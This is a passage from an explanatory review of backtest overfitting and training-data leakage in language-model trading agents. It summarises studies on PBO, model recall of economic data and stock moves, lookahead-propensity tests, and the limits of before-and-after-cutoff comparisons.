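| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

PBO falls when one strategy is clearly better or the record is longer, and rises with the number of trials, as it should. The levels are misleading, though, because fixing a series' full-period ratio at zero all but guarantees that the in-sample winner does badly out-of-sample, as with the shifted random walks in the previous section. Real worthless strategies have no such constraint, so their out-of-sample rank is a matter of chance and PBO should average about 50%. Without the constraint, PBO in the middle case with 100 series and 1,000 days would also drop, to roughly 45%.

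A more realistic test used the 8,800 monthly trading rules from the previous section, the best of which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 on random prices. PBO was 55%, and 53% of the winners' out-of-sample Sharpe ratios were negative. The researchers then planted a real effect by raising average returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but PBO fell to 13%. PBO can therefore distinguish between backtests with similar Sharpe ratios. The researchers suggest rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%, which would have excluded the rule with the real effect.

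They also checked the method's accuracy against two direct calculations of the probability. The average error was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9, and nearly all the errors were overestimates. This supports the method less than the figures suggest, because both calculations used series with the same artificial constraint, and each PBO figure was an average over 1,000 datasets, while a tester has only one.

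### What PBO leaves out

PBO compares configurations only with each other. If twenty prompts all lose money but one reliably loses the least, PBO is close to zero. If all twenty are equally good, PBO is about 50%, even though any of them would be worth using. JPMorgan's eight agents all beat their benchmarks after adjustment for risk, so a high PBO among them would mean only that their ranking was unreliable.

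The choice of trials also affects the result. In the worked example, suppose the tester adds four prompts that lose 5% in every block. They never win in-sample, but they fill the bottom four places out-of-sample. The original winners now rank between fifth and seventh from the bottom out of eight, which puts them all above the median, so PBO falls from 50% to zero. Leaving out trials also distorts PBO, because the median then comes from an unrepresentative group. Bailey and colleagues therefore ask researchers to include every configuration they tested, but none that was obviously flawed from the start.

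PBO is harder to apply when a tester searches step by step, for example by repeatedly rewriting a prompt in response to its results. Bailey and colleagues would enter only the final version in the matrix, so a single search leaves one column, which is too few for a meaningful PBO. They also warn against using PBO to guide the search, because the tester would then be overfitting to PBO itself.

The method is also limited because its splits overlap. With sixteen blocks, Bailey and colleagues put the standard error of the estimate below half a percentage point, but this treats the 12,870 splits as independent even though they all come from the same sixteen blocks. In *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019) criticize the method for ignoring the resulting correlation between splits, which makes the real uncertainty much larger. In the worked example,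 prompt 1 won exactly the three splits that included block A, so one unusual block decided half of the result.

Koshiyama and Firoozye also dispute the claim that the method preserves the order of time. It keeps the days within each block in order, but it joins blocks that were years apart and often selects a strategy on later data and tests it on earlier data. This matters little if the only question is whether the winner was lucky, but it matters more if markets have changed, because an investor can only choose a strategy using past data and earn returns in the future. An agent's saved notes cause a further problem, because if the agent writes down a lesson in block A and trades on it in block B, the two blocks are connected even when one is in-sample and the other out-of-sample.

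Marcos López de Prado, one of the inventors of PBO, later developed purged cross-validation to keep information from the test period out of the training data. Suppose a tester trains a model to predict returns over the next twenty days. A training example from 1 March then depends on prices from later that month, which may be part of the test period. Purging deletes such examples from the training data. An embargo also deletes examples from just after the test period, since events in the test period may still affect them. These steps work for a model that the tester trains from scratch on each split, but they cannot remove what a language model learned from its original training text.

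PBO also cannot detect errors in the data or the simulator. An agent that has memorized the outcomes could outperform the others in every block and easily pass the test.

### What happened to real backtests

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms, built by users of the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later results. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. This is partly because the later results are noisy. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so if the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for users who had run more backtests, which is better evidence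 of overfitting than the low percentage explained.

Commercial products also did much worse after launch than in their backtests. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez, examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. According to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 to 0.31. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative ratio.

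The 2008 crash might explain such a result, so Suhonen and his colleagues also compared only the three years before each launch with the three years after. The median drop was still 62%, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The drop was also about 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This is consistent with overfitting, because complex strategies have more settings to adjust, but they may also have been harder to run in practice or quicker to lose their edge as markets adapted.

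The larger study *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) suggests that launch timing is another cause. It followed 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Scaled to 10% volatility, their average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after, a drop in Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. Returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points for the 20% of strategies launched after the weakest results for their type, and fell by about 4 points for the 20% launched after the strongest. The institutions had apparently launched products when that type of strategy was doing well, and returns fell when the good period ended.

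Liu, who works for an asset manager, also tested whether a backtest identifies the better strategies within a style. One extra point of return before launch predicted 0.14 extra points after launch, but only 0.03 points relative to similar strategies. Part of that difference may arise because the first figure is scaled for volatility and the second is not. Still, a tester who compares an AI agent with a 60/40 portfolio could credit the agent with skill when it only favoured a style that did well over the test period.

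### Does the same apply to published research?

Academic findings have held up better. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published predictors of stock returns, such as a low price relative to earnings. Each predictor had passed a 95% significance test in its original paper and could be reproduced with public data, according to CXO Advisory's *Effects of In-sample Bias and Market Adaptation on Stock Anomalies*. Compared with the original sample, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

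The middle period is the most informative about overfitting because few investors could have known about the predictor yet. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline in that period as an upper limit on the effect of selecting lucky results. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it, which would mean that most of the decline occurred in effects that had been real.

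Some economists go further and reject the idea of a replication crisis. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, found that most published factors replicate, fall into 13 themes and work in data from 93 countries. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* reports their replication rate as 82%, compared with 35% in more pessimistic studies. Much of the disagreement is about how to treat a large number of trials. Harvey, Liu and Zhu responded to the hundreds of published factors by demanding stronger evidence for each. Jensen and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which similar factors support each other, so having many of them can strengthen the evidence. This is reasonable if the factors reflect a common cause, but less so if they share a historical accident, which is why the results from other countries matter.

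Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann also argued in 2022 that publication bias is modest. They estimated that it accounts for 10% to 15% of the average published return, and that fewer than 10% of the published predictors are false. Their argument rests partly on the t-statistics, many of which are far above the usual threshold of 2. If researchers had mostly published chance results, the t-statistics would cluster just above that threshold.

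These findings can be reconciled with the 73% drop, because a factor can replicate and still earn much less than its original paper reported. Replication studies also often ignore trading costs. LeCompte notes in *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability* that an early version of the work by Jensen and colleagues used returns before costs. The bank products also differed from academic factors, since many had complicated rules and their sellers chose when to launch them.

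A typical backtest of an AI agent is probably more like those of the Quantopian algorithms and the bank products than those of the academic factors. It has many adjustable settings, its developers often keep their failed trials private, and nobody has repeated it in 93 countries, as was done for the factors. A large drop in performance in live trading would therefore be unsurprising even for an agent with no memory of the test period.

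## What does a language model remember about the period it is tested on?

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and much of that text describes events whose outcome the writer already knew. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. News articles over the following months described the loan and the jump together. A model trained on those articles links Kodak in July 2020 with a rising share price, even if the question used in a later backtest never appeared in its training text.

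A language model can strongly link a company and a date to the stock's movement that day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, 2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the stock closed up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

The model stores the outcomes it remembers in its parameters, the numbers set during training, so no simulator can filter them out. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) defines this leakage by comparing the model's answer to a question about a past date with the answer the same model would have given if its training text had ended on that date. If the two differ, later information has affected the answer.

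Leakage in this sense affects more than forecasts. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate the tone of a 2007 article about housing as "optimistic", while one trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might rate it "negative". An agent that uses a model only to score news or list a company's risks can therefore still trade on hindsight. Copying a company's name or reported revenue out of a document is usually safe, since the right answer doesn't depend on what happened later.

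Comparing a model with a version of it whose training stopped earlier is hard, because nobody has the earlier version. Lopez-Lira and his colleagues prove that the ordinary model's answers can't replace this comparison without further assumptions. A correct forecast may come from skill or recall, and a wrong one doesn't rule out recall, since the model may be imitating what forecasters believed at the time. A model that reproduces a figure in a memory test must have encoded it, but failure to reproduce the figure doesn't show that it wasn't encoded, because the model may reproduce it under a different prompt.

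### Recall of economic data

The simplest way to test what a model remembers is to ask it for past data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, for the values of economic indicators on specific dates. They compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for October 2023 to February 2025.

| Indicator and measure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
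|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Unemployment rate, correctly placed above or below a threshold | 99% | 53% |
| 10-year Treasury yield, correctly placed above or below a threshold | 98% | 29% |
| Monthly change in US jobs, average error | 0.0% (last ten years before the cutoff) | 97.4% |

The later period has only 17 months, so its percentages are rough, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 99% to 53%. The unemployment error stays small after the cutoff, probably because the rate moves slowly and repeating the last known value gets close. The monthly change in jobs is far more erratic, and the model's answers for it went from near-perfect to useless.

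GPT-4o could also give the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates. It recalled individual share prices better for prominent companies and recent years. It could date sets of front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* almost perfectly, and a trading agent normally receives headlines, so its model may be able to work out the date even if the simulator doesn't show it.

Recall varies considerably between models and indicators, so a tester can't assume that one model's memory resembles another's. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running each question ten times and averaging the answers. The answers for quarterly unemployment and inflation were fairly accurate back to the Second World War. Those for GDP growth and industrial production followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. The typical error for GDP growth in the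 2010s was about 1.1 percentage points, far more than the 0.15 that another study found for GPT-4o. The two studies measured error differently, but Crane and his colleagues also attribute the higher recall in the other study to the model or the prompt.

Even imprecise recall can leak information from the future, because it can mix in later revisions. When the Fed researchers asked for the first published estimate of GDP growth, the answers resembled a blend of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. If an office first reported 2% growth and later revised it to 3%, the model would tend to answer about 2.3%, while an economist working at the time of the first report would have had only the 2% figure.

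The model also recalled release dates imprecisely. It was often within a few days of the correct date for an individual statistic, but because there are many statistics, on a typical day it had a good chance of wrongly treating at least one major release as already public. An agent forecasting inflation in a simulated March could therefore use a February figure that had not yet been published.

### Telling a model to forget

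Researchers often instruct a model to "use only information available in 2010" or something similar. Lopez-Lira and his colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after it. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen sharply after 2010. Accuracy was 40% after the model's real training cutoff, but that period contains only five full quarters, of which the model got two right.

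Crane and colleagues tested for a subtler failure, in which later events influence a model's answer about an earlier period. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimate of GDP growth in a given quarter and told it not to use anything from later quarters. They then compared its answers with the next quarter's surprise, meaning the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If the model had followed the instruction, the two should have been unrelated. Between 1990 and 2024, leaving out 2020, each extra percentage point of surprise was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher, after controlling for current growth, past growth and the forecasters' expectations. The association disappears without the controls, and also when a single regression covers 1960 to 2024 with 2020 included. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems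 right.

They also asked the model to pretend to be a forecaster at each past date. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it knew, and comparable to those of professional forecasters. By itself, that result could reflect real ability or leakage. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard benchmarks in the simulated past but were largely inaccurate in real time.

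Another approach is to change the date and keep the data. If an agent sees the same growth and employment figures under a true date and a false one, any difference in its forecasts must come from the date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) uses such pairs for economic forecasts. *HindsightBench* (2026) also checks whether giving an agent a date leads it to predict what it remembers happening then. For example, an agent told that it is September 2008 might predict a crash even if the figures come from a calm year.

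### Recall of individual stocks

Stock returns are a harder test than unemployment because they are noisy and there are far more of them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduced rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays 2020, 2022 and most of 2026 for 56 large US stocks. As part of the benchmark, Wang asked models how a named stock had moved over a specific 20-day window in 2022, without giving them any data.

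GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so the true correlation may be zero.

The other models' scores ranged widely, from 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. The interval for Haiku included zero. If this pattern holds more widely, ranking models by their backtested returns could partly rank them by memory. But recall does not necessarily lead to profit. In this benchmark, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real company names did not improve its forecasts.

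### The lookahead-propensity test

Recall tests show what a model has stored. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether a particular set of forecasts makes use of it. For each company and date, they ask whether the stock went up or down and tell the model to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model writes a token it assigns a probability to every possible one, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of the three answers. Lookahead propensity is then

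LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". The measure doesn't use the actual outcome, so a model that is confidently wrong also scores 1.

The researchers describe a contaminated forecast as

forecast = what the news justifies + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. L, which they measure by LAP, is how much the model has memorized about that company and date. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is how much of this memory enters the forecast. Suppose the news justifies a gain of 0.2%, the stock beats that by 3 points, and γ is 0.5. With L at 1 the forecast is 1.7%, and with L at 0 it is 0.2%. So if γ is above zero, forecasts should be more accurate where LAP is high. The test looks for that pattern with a regression:

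return = a × signal + b × LAP + c × (signal × LAP) + company and date effects + noise

The signal is +1 if the model reads a headline as good news, 0 if neutral and −1 if bad. A positive interaction, c, means that the signal predicts returns better where the model has more to recall. After the training cutoff, L should be zero everywhere, so the memory term drops out of the forecast whatever γ is, and the interaction should disappear.

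The researchers applied this to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, read by Llama-3.3-70B, whose cutoff is December 2023. On days with a LAP of 0, good headlines were followed by next-day returns 0.14 points higher than those after neutral headlines. With a LAP of 1, the difference was 0.30 points. The interaction between LAP and how good the headline was had a t-statistic of 3.64, which fell to 1.06 in 2024, after the model's cutoff.

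The drop to 1.06 is weaker evidence than it looks. LAP stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, and with so little variation the regression was unlikely to detect an interaction even if there was one. The fall in LAP itself is more convincing, since about 23% of the answers had a LAP of at least 0.95 before the cutoff.

The positive interaction has another possible explanation. Models probably store the most about famous days, and those days often have large price moves. If a reader with no memory of the period had correctly judged the Kodak headline to be good news, an enormous return would also have followed. Average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when prices were very volatile. Company and date effects adjust for average returns, but the same headline signal can still predict a larger return on a turbulent day.

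The study's best evidence of memory avoids this problem because it uses no headlines. The difference P(up) − P(down), taken from the recall question alone, predicted next-day returns with a t-statistic of 3.53. All of this predictive power was in the half of the sample with higher LAP. The headline signal still predicted returns in 2024, with a t-statistic of 6.47, so memory was not the only source of its predictive power.

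In a second application, the researchers used earnings calls to predict company investment. The interaction was again positive before the cutoff, but only just significant (t = 2.01).

### Wang's earnings and bad-news study

Company earnings reports are a natural test of whether an agent has real foresight, because their dates are known in advance and they can move share prices sharply. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents before 598 earnings announcements by the same 56 companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026.

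The agent decided at the market close two trading days before the day the price would react. Its order filled at the next open, and the position closed at the end of the reaction day. Wang scored each trade by the stock's return minus that of the S&P 500, after costs. The single-call agent saw only recent headlines, while the multi-step agent also saw prices, the results of similar companies and data on short selling. Every agent ran twice, once with the ticker and dates shown (named) and once with both hidden (blind). Wang also instructed the models not to use anything they might remember about what happened afterwards.

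Most agents simply bought. Buying before every announcement earned 18.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade. That return was not significantly different from zero, and no agent did significantly better. The agents got the direction right 47% to 55% of the time.

Given only the stock, its sector and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the price reaction correctly for 57.9% of all reports, more than any agent that had read the news. It was correct for 59.2% of the reports published before its training cutoff and 53.3% of later ones. Before the cutoff it chose to trade 173 times, and those trades earned 18.5 basis points per announcement. It chose not to trade on any of the 137 announcements after the cutoff.

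With samples of this size, 59.2% is clearly better than a coin toss, but the fall to 53.3% is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The refusal to trade is more informative. It resembles the collapse of LAP in 2024, in that the model stopped giving definite answers when it had no stored outcome.

Memory had the largest effect on profit in a multi-step agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

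| Gemini-based agent | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Named run, basis points per announcement | +32.6 | −25.5 |
| Named run, share of directions called correctly | 58% | 45% |
| Named minus blind, basis points of alpha | +30.3 | −22.0 |
| 95% interval for that difference | +16.5 to +46.2 | −44.9 to +0.2 |

The fall from +32.6 to −25.5 basis points overstates the role of memory, because the market also changed. Google gives this model's cutoff as January 2025, so every later announcement in the study is from 2026. Buying before every announcement that year lost 32.6 basis points per announcement, while the same strategy earned 71.2 in 2020. Comparing named and blind runs on the same announcements removes most of the effect of this market change. Before the cutoff, the blind agent earned only 1.4 basis points, so nearly all the profit depended on knowing which company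 and date it was trading.

The result remains statistically significant after correcting for the twelve such comparisons Wang made before the cutoffs, but it comes from a single run of one model. For the multi-step agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, names changed the result by less than 7 basis points in either period. A single-call version of the Gemini agent did slightly better with names both before and after the cutoff, which memory of outcomes can't explain.

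Wang's other test covered 409 days on which a stock fell at least 3% after bad news. After each fall, the agent could buy the stock and hold it for 20 trading days. Buying every one of these stocks beat the average of the 56 by 0.94%, and no agent's selections did significantly better than that. When given the names, the Gemini-based agent judged 368 of 385 falls to be overreactions and bought 96% of the stocks.

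The clearest sign of memory here was in the agents' warnings that a stock would fall another 10%. Wang scored these warnings by the chance that a stock that did fall that far had received a stronger warning than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For the 2020 drops, the Gemini-based agent scored 0.73 when it saw company names and 0.57 when they were hidden. But names also helped some agents choose stocks after the training cutoff, so part of the benefit of seeing names may come from knowing what kind of company had fallen.

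### When knowing the company makes the answer worse

Company names can also make a model's judgements of news worse. In 2023 Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin used GPT-3.5 to judge news headlines and traded on the results. Within the model's training period, trading did better when the company names were removed from the headlines. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of the news, and that this "distraction effect" outweighed any benefit from remembering what happened next. For example, a model with a positive view of Apple might rate a bad headline about Apple too favourably.

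In Wang's earnings study, names lowered the multi-step Gemini agent's alpha by 41.1 basis points per announcement, with an interval from 17.2 to 64.7, on the 75 announcements from July 2026 onwards. If names mattered only through memory, the difference should have been near zero. Distraction may explain the result, but the other models showed nothing similar, so it may also be an accident of a single run.

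The gap in performance between a run that shows the model company names and one that hides them combines the effects of recall, distraction and legitimate knowledge of the company. The gap can therefore be zero despite leakage, because distraction can cancel its effect.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

All the before-and-after comparisons above depend on the training cutoff. The cutoff date a vendor publishes may differ from the effective cutoff, which is when the model's knowledge ends.

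The effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one because people take time to write about events. News reports of an inflation figure appear within minutes, but books and academic papers follow months or years later, so a model's training text contains relatively little about the last months before its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated cutoff was April 2024, and Crane and his colleagues found that its errors for most indicators roughly doubled over the preceding year. This fits the audit mentioned earlier, which placed the cutoffs of 2026 models three to six months before the stated dates.

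A model's knowledge can extend past its stated training cutoff. Crane and his colleagues note that developers may accidentally mix newer text into the training data. After the main training, people who know about recent events also rate or correct the model's answers. Lopez-Lira and his colleagues see no evidence that this later stage extends what a model knows, but even a little later knowledge could contaminate a test that the researchers believe to be clean.

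A model also doesn't necessarily have a single effective cutoff. *HindsightBench* cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues that estimates a separate cutoff for each source of text. A model might have been trained on encyclopedia articles up to one month and financial news up to another. The protocol also distinguishes what a model can recall when asked from what affects its decisions, and these could have different cutoffs too.

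A tester who starts at the stated cutoff only loses some usable months if the effective cutoff is earlier, but tests the model partly on outcomes it remembers if the effective cutoff is later. The tester can guard against this by leaving a gap after the stated cutoff. In Wang's earnings study, the latest stated cutoff among the models was February 2026, and the final test began in July. The tester can also ask the lookahead-propensity question for each month and start only where the model consistently answers "unknown", although a model that doesn't recall an outcome when asked directly may still use it in a forecast.

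## Does a fall in performance after the training cutoff prove leakage?

Leakage would make an agent's performance fall after its model's training cutoff, but so would several other things. An agent that trades on remembered outcomes should do worse once it has none to remember. Many testers therefore compare results from before and after the cutoff and treat a fall as a sign of leakage. Look-Ahead-Bench, a benchmark for financial language models, relies on this comparison.

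### The evidence in Profit Mirage

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for blaming leakage. They ran five published trading agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff is October 2023. The agents traded stocks from the technology-heavy NASDAQ-100 from April to September 2021 and again from July to December 2024. The market rose 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second, so a stronger market can't explain better results in the first.

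Every agent did much worse in 2024. Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON), and total returns by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem).

The researchers then altered the information the agents received. For each of ten large companies, they picked 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023. For Nvidia's earnings report of 25 May 2022, they replaced revenue of $8.29 billion, up 46% from a year earlier, with a disappointing $7.64 billion, and lowered the company's outlook for the next quarter. For Tesla, they reversed the price trend of the preceding five days. An agent that relies on its inputs should often change its prediction after such edits, but FinMem kept the same prediction in 82% of cases. Even TradingAgents, the most responsive of the five agents, did so in 69%.

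A direct test of memory used 2,000 questions about the same 18 months. For Microsoft's highest price on 8 November 2022, which was $243.74, GPT-4o answered $243.90. Average scores across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 were 85% on prices, 90% on price trends and 93% on the effects of major events. The scoring was fairly generous, with full marks for a price within 1% and half marks within 3%.

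In the last experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately exposed two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to the outcomes by training them further on data from 2020 to 2022 about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, which the new training data covered, rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen and from 55% to 77% for Llama. On unseen data, accuracy fell by 22% for Qwen and 18% for Llama. They conclude that financial agents are "regurgitating history" instead of trading.

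### What one pair of periods can show

Each six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2. A drop from 3 to 1.3, or 57%, would be less than one standard error. Performance fell for all five agents, but, like JPMorgan's eight, they had too much in common to count as independent tests.

Different stocks also led the market in 2021 and 2024, and prices may have been easier to trade in one period than in the other. The agents date from 2023 and 2024, so their designers may have tuned them on data from around the earlier period. Ordinary overfitting could then explain a large part of the fall. The bank products discussed earlier were rule-based and had no language model's memory to draw on, yet their median Sharpe ratio fell by about three-quarters after launch.

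The experiment with altered inputs lacks a comparison from after the cutoff. An agent can ignore its inputs without remembering anything, for example because it nearly always buys. If an agent chooses at random, buying 80% of the time, holding 10% and selling 10%, two of its decisions will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), not far below the 69% agreement for TradingAgents. If the agents had responded much more to altered inputs in 2024 than in 2022, that would have been good evidence of memory.

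The recall test shows that the models had stored the outcomes, but not that the agents profited from them. In Wang's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to profit from stored outcomes. The extra training shows that teaching a model the outcomes can raise its measured accuracy, so leakage is a credible explanation for the fall in performance. But it is weak evidence of the size of the effect in GPT-4o, because GPT-4o saw those outcomes among a vast amount of other text.

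*Profit Mirage* also contains results that fit poorly with its strongest claim, that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff. In a separate test covering July 2024 to June 2025, the paper compares its own system, FactFin, with nine others. Three of the nine, including TradingAgents, earned more than a buy-and-hold strategy on all six assets tested. These results undermine the idea that the three agents' performance vanished, though one year of returns doesn't establish that they had skill.

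### Skill, recency and leakage

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) divides a backtest score into skill, leakage and recency. Skill is what the tester wants to measure. Leakage is the improvement that comes from remembered outcomes. Recency is legitimate knowledge that makes a model better on dates near its cutoff. For example, a model with a cutoff of October 2023 has good information about the chip industry in that month, but that information is out of date by late 2024. An agent that uses the model will probably do worse in late 2024 even if it never remembered any share prices.

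*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured how accuracy changes over time on 31,510 forecasting questions generated from daily news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, the models' performance fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice questions. Performance still fell over time when the models could read recent news articles. Outdated knowledge may explain much of the decline, but the models may also have answered some older questions from memory, and the trend alone doesn't separate the two effects.

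Zhang and Stadie prove that this difficulty is general. They score each forecast by its squared error, also called the Brier score. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Their starting point is

measured error = honest error − leakage, or m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

where x describes how hard the question is and g is the time from the cutoff to the date when the answer became known. Honest error is what the model would score using only legitimate information, and it may vary with g in any way because of recency. L is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it.

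The tester observes only m. Suppose the average error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Perhaps the model has no memory of the outcomes and its honest error before the cutoff really is 0.15, because it knows more about that period. Or perhaps its honest error is 0.20 throughout, and memory removes 0.05 before the cutoff. The forecasts and outcomes are identical in both cases. The average leakage B can therefore lie anywhere in the range

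0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average measured error before the cutoff)

which is 0 to 0.85 here. More questions would pin down the 0.15 more precisely, but they would not narrow the range.

The upper end of the range is unrealistic because it requires an honest model to be completely wrong every time. If the honest model does no worse on average than answering 0.5 every time, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. That range is still consistent with both a clean model and a badly contaminated one.

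### Models that fail the check without leakage

Zhang and Stadie also showed that the before-and-after check raises false alarms in practice. They used 1,646 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. These questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and their answers became known between July 2024 and July 2026. Each model's score was how much lower its squared error was than the human crowd's. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, then split these into an earlier and a later half, as an auditor with the wrong cutoff date might.

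GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. If the stated cutoffs are correct, memory can't be the reason. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but its questions covered a much shorter period, March to July 2026. When the researchers restricted all five models to that period, every gap was 0.017 or less.

The researchers attribute the gaps to recency. Changes in the questions could also contribute, for instance if the crowd was easier to beat early on, but the check would still have indicated leakage where there was none.

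The cutoff dates are a more serious concern. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's real cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. Zhang and Stadie argue that the gaps would not have disappeared together if a stated date had been badly wrong. This argument is weak for GPT-5.5, whose stated cutoff is December 2025. If its real cutoff were in February 2026, starting the test in March would remove both the leakage and the gap. GPT-5 is a better example because its stated cutoff is September 2024, so a few extra months would cover only a small part of its test period.

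Steady performance across the cutoff doesn't prove that a test is free of leakage, either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. When the researchers made fill-in-the-blank questions from paper abstracts instead, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set of papers. The models had probably seen many of the older papers in training, but only the questions that reused the original wording revealed it.

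In the headline study by Gao and colleagues, too, the model's readings did not become less useful after the cutoff, despite the signs of memory before it. Each step towards a more favourable reading was associated with a next-day return 0.21 points higher before the cutoff and about 0.4 points higher in 2024. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have missed the leakage.

### How much a partial memory is worth

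A model doesn't have to remember an outcome fully to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the actual outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the strength of the pull. With no memory w is 0, and with full recall it is 1. If b₀ is the squared error of the honest forecast, memory reduces the error by

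leakage = b₀ × w × (2 − w)

If a forecast made without leakage gives a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. Leakage that pulls the forecast halfway to the outcome moves it to 0.7 and lowers the error to 0.3² = 0.09, a reduction of 75%. A pull of 0.3 would reduce the original error by 51%.

The gain also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without leakage. If that forecast was already 0.9 and the event happened, the same move halfway toward the outcome reduces the squared error only from 0.01 to 0.0025. Leakage therefore matters most on surprising events that the training text covered well, such as the crash of March 2020. An average rate of contamination can hide this effect, because a model might have memorized only a few outcomes but gain a lot from each.

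An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), supports this for finance. They found that suppressing the model's later knowledge reduced its score by 0.002 for predicting legal cases, 0.080 for estimating basketball salaries and 0.102 for ranking stocks.

The formula leaves out misleading memories, such as a model confusing one year's crash with another's. The factor w(2 − w) comes from squaring the error, so the formula does not apply directly to trading profits, where a small change in the forecast may affect no trades or a very large one.

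### Two ways to measure leakage

Since scores alone can't reveal leakage, the tester needs some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

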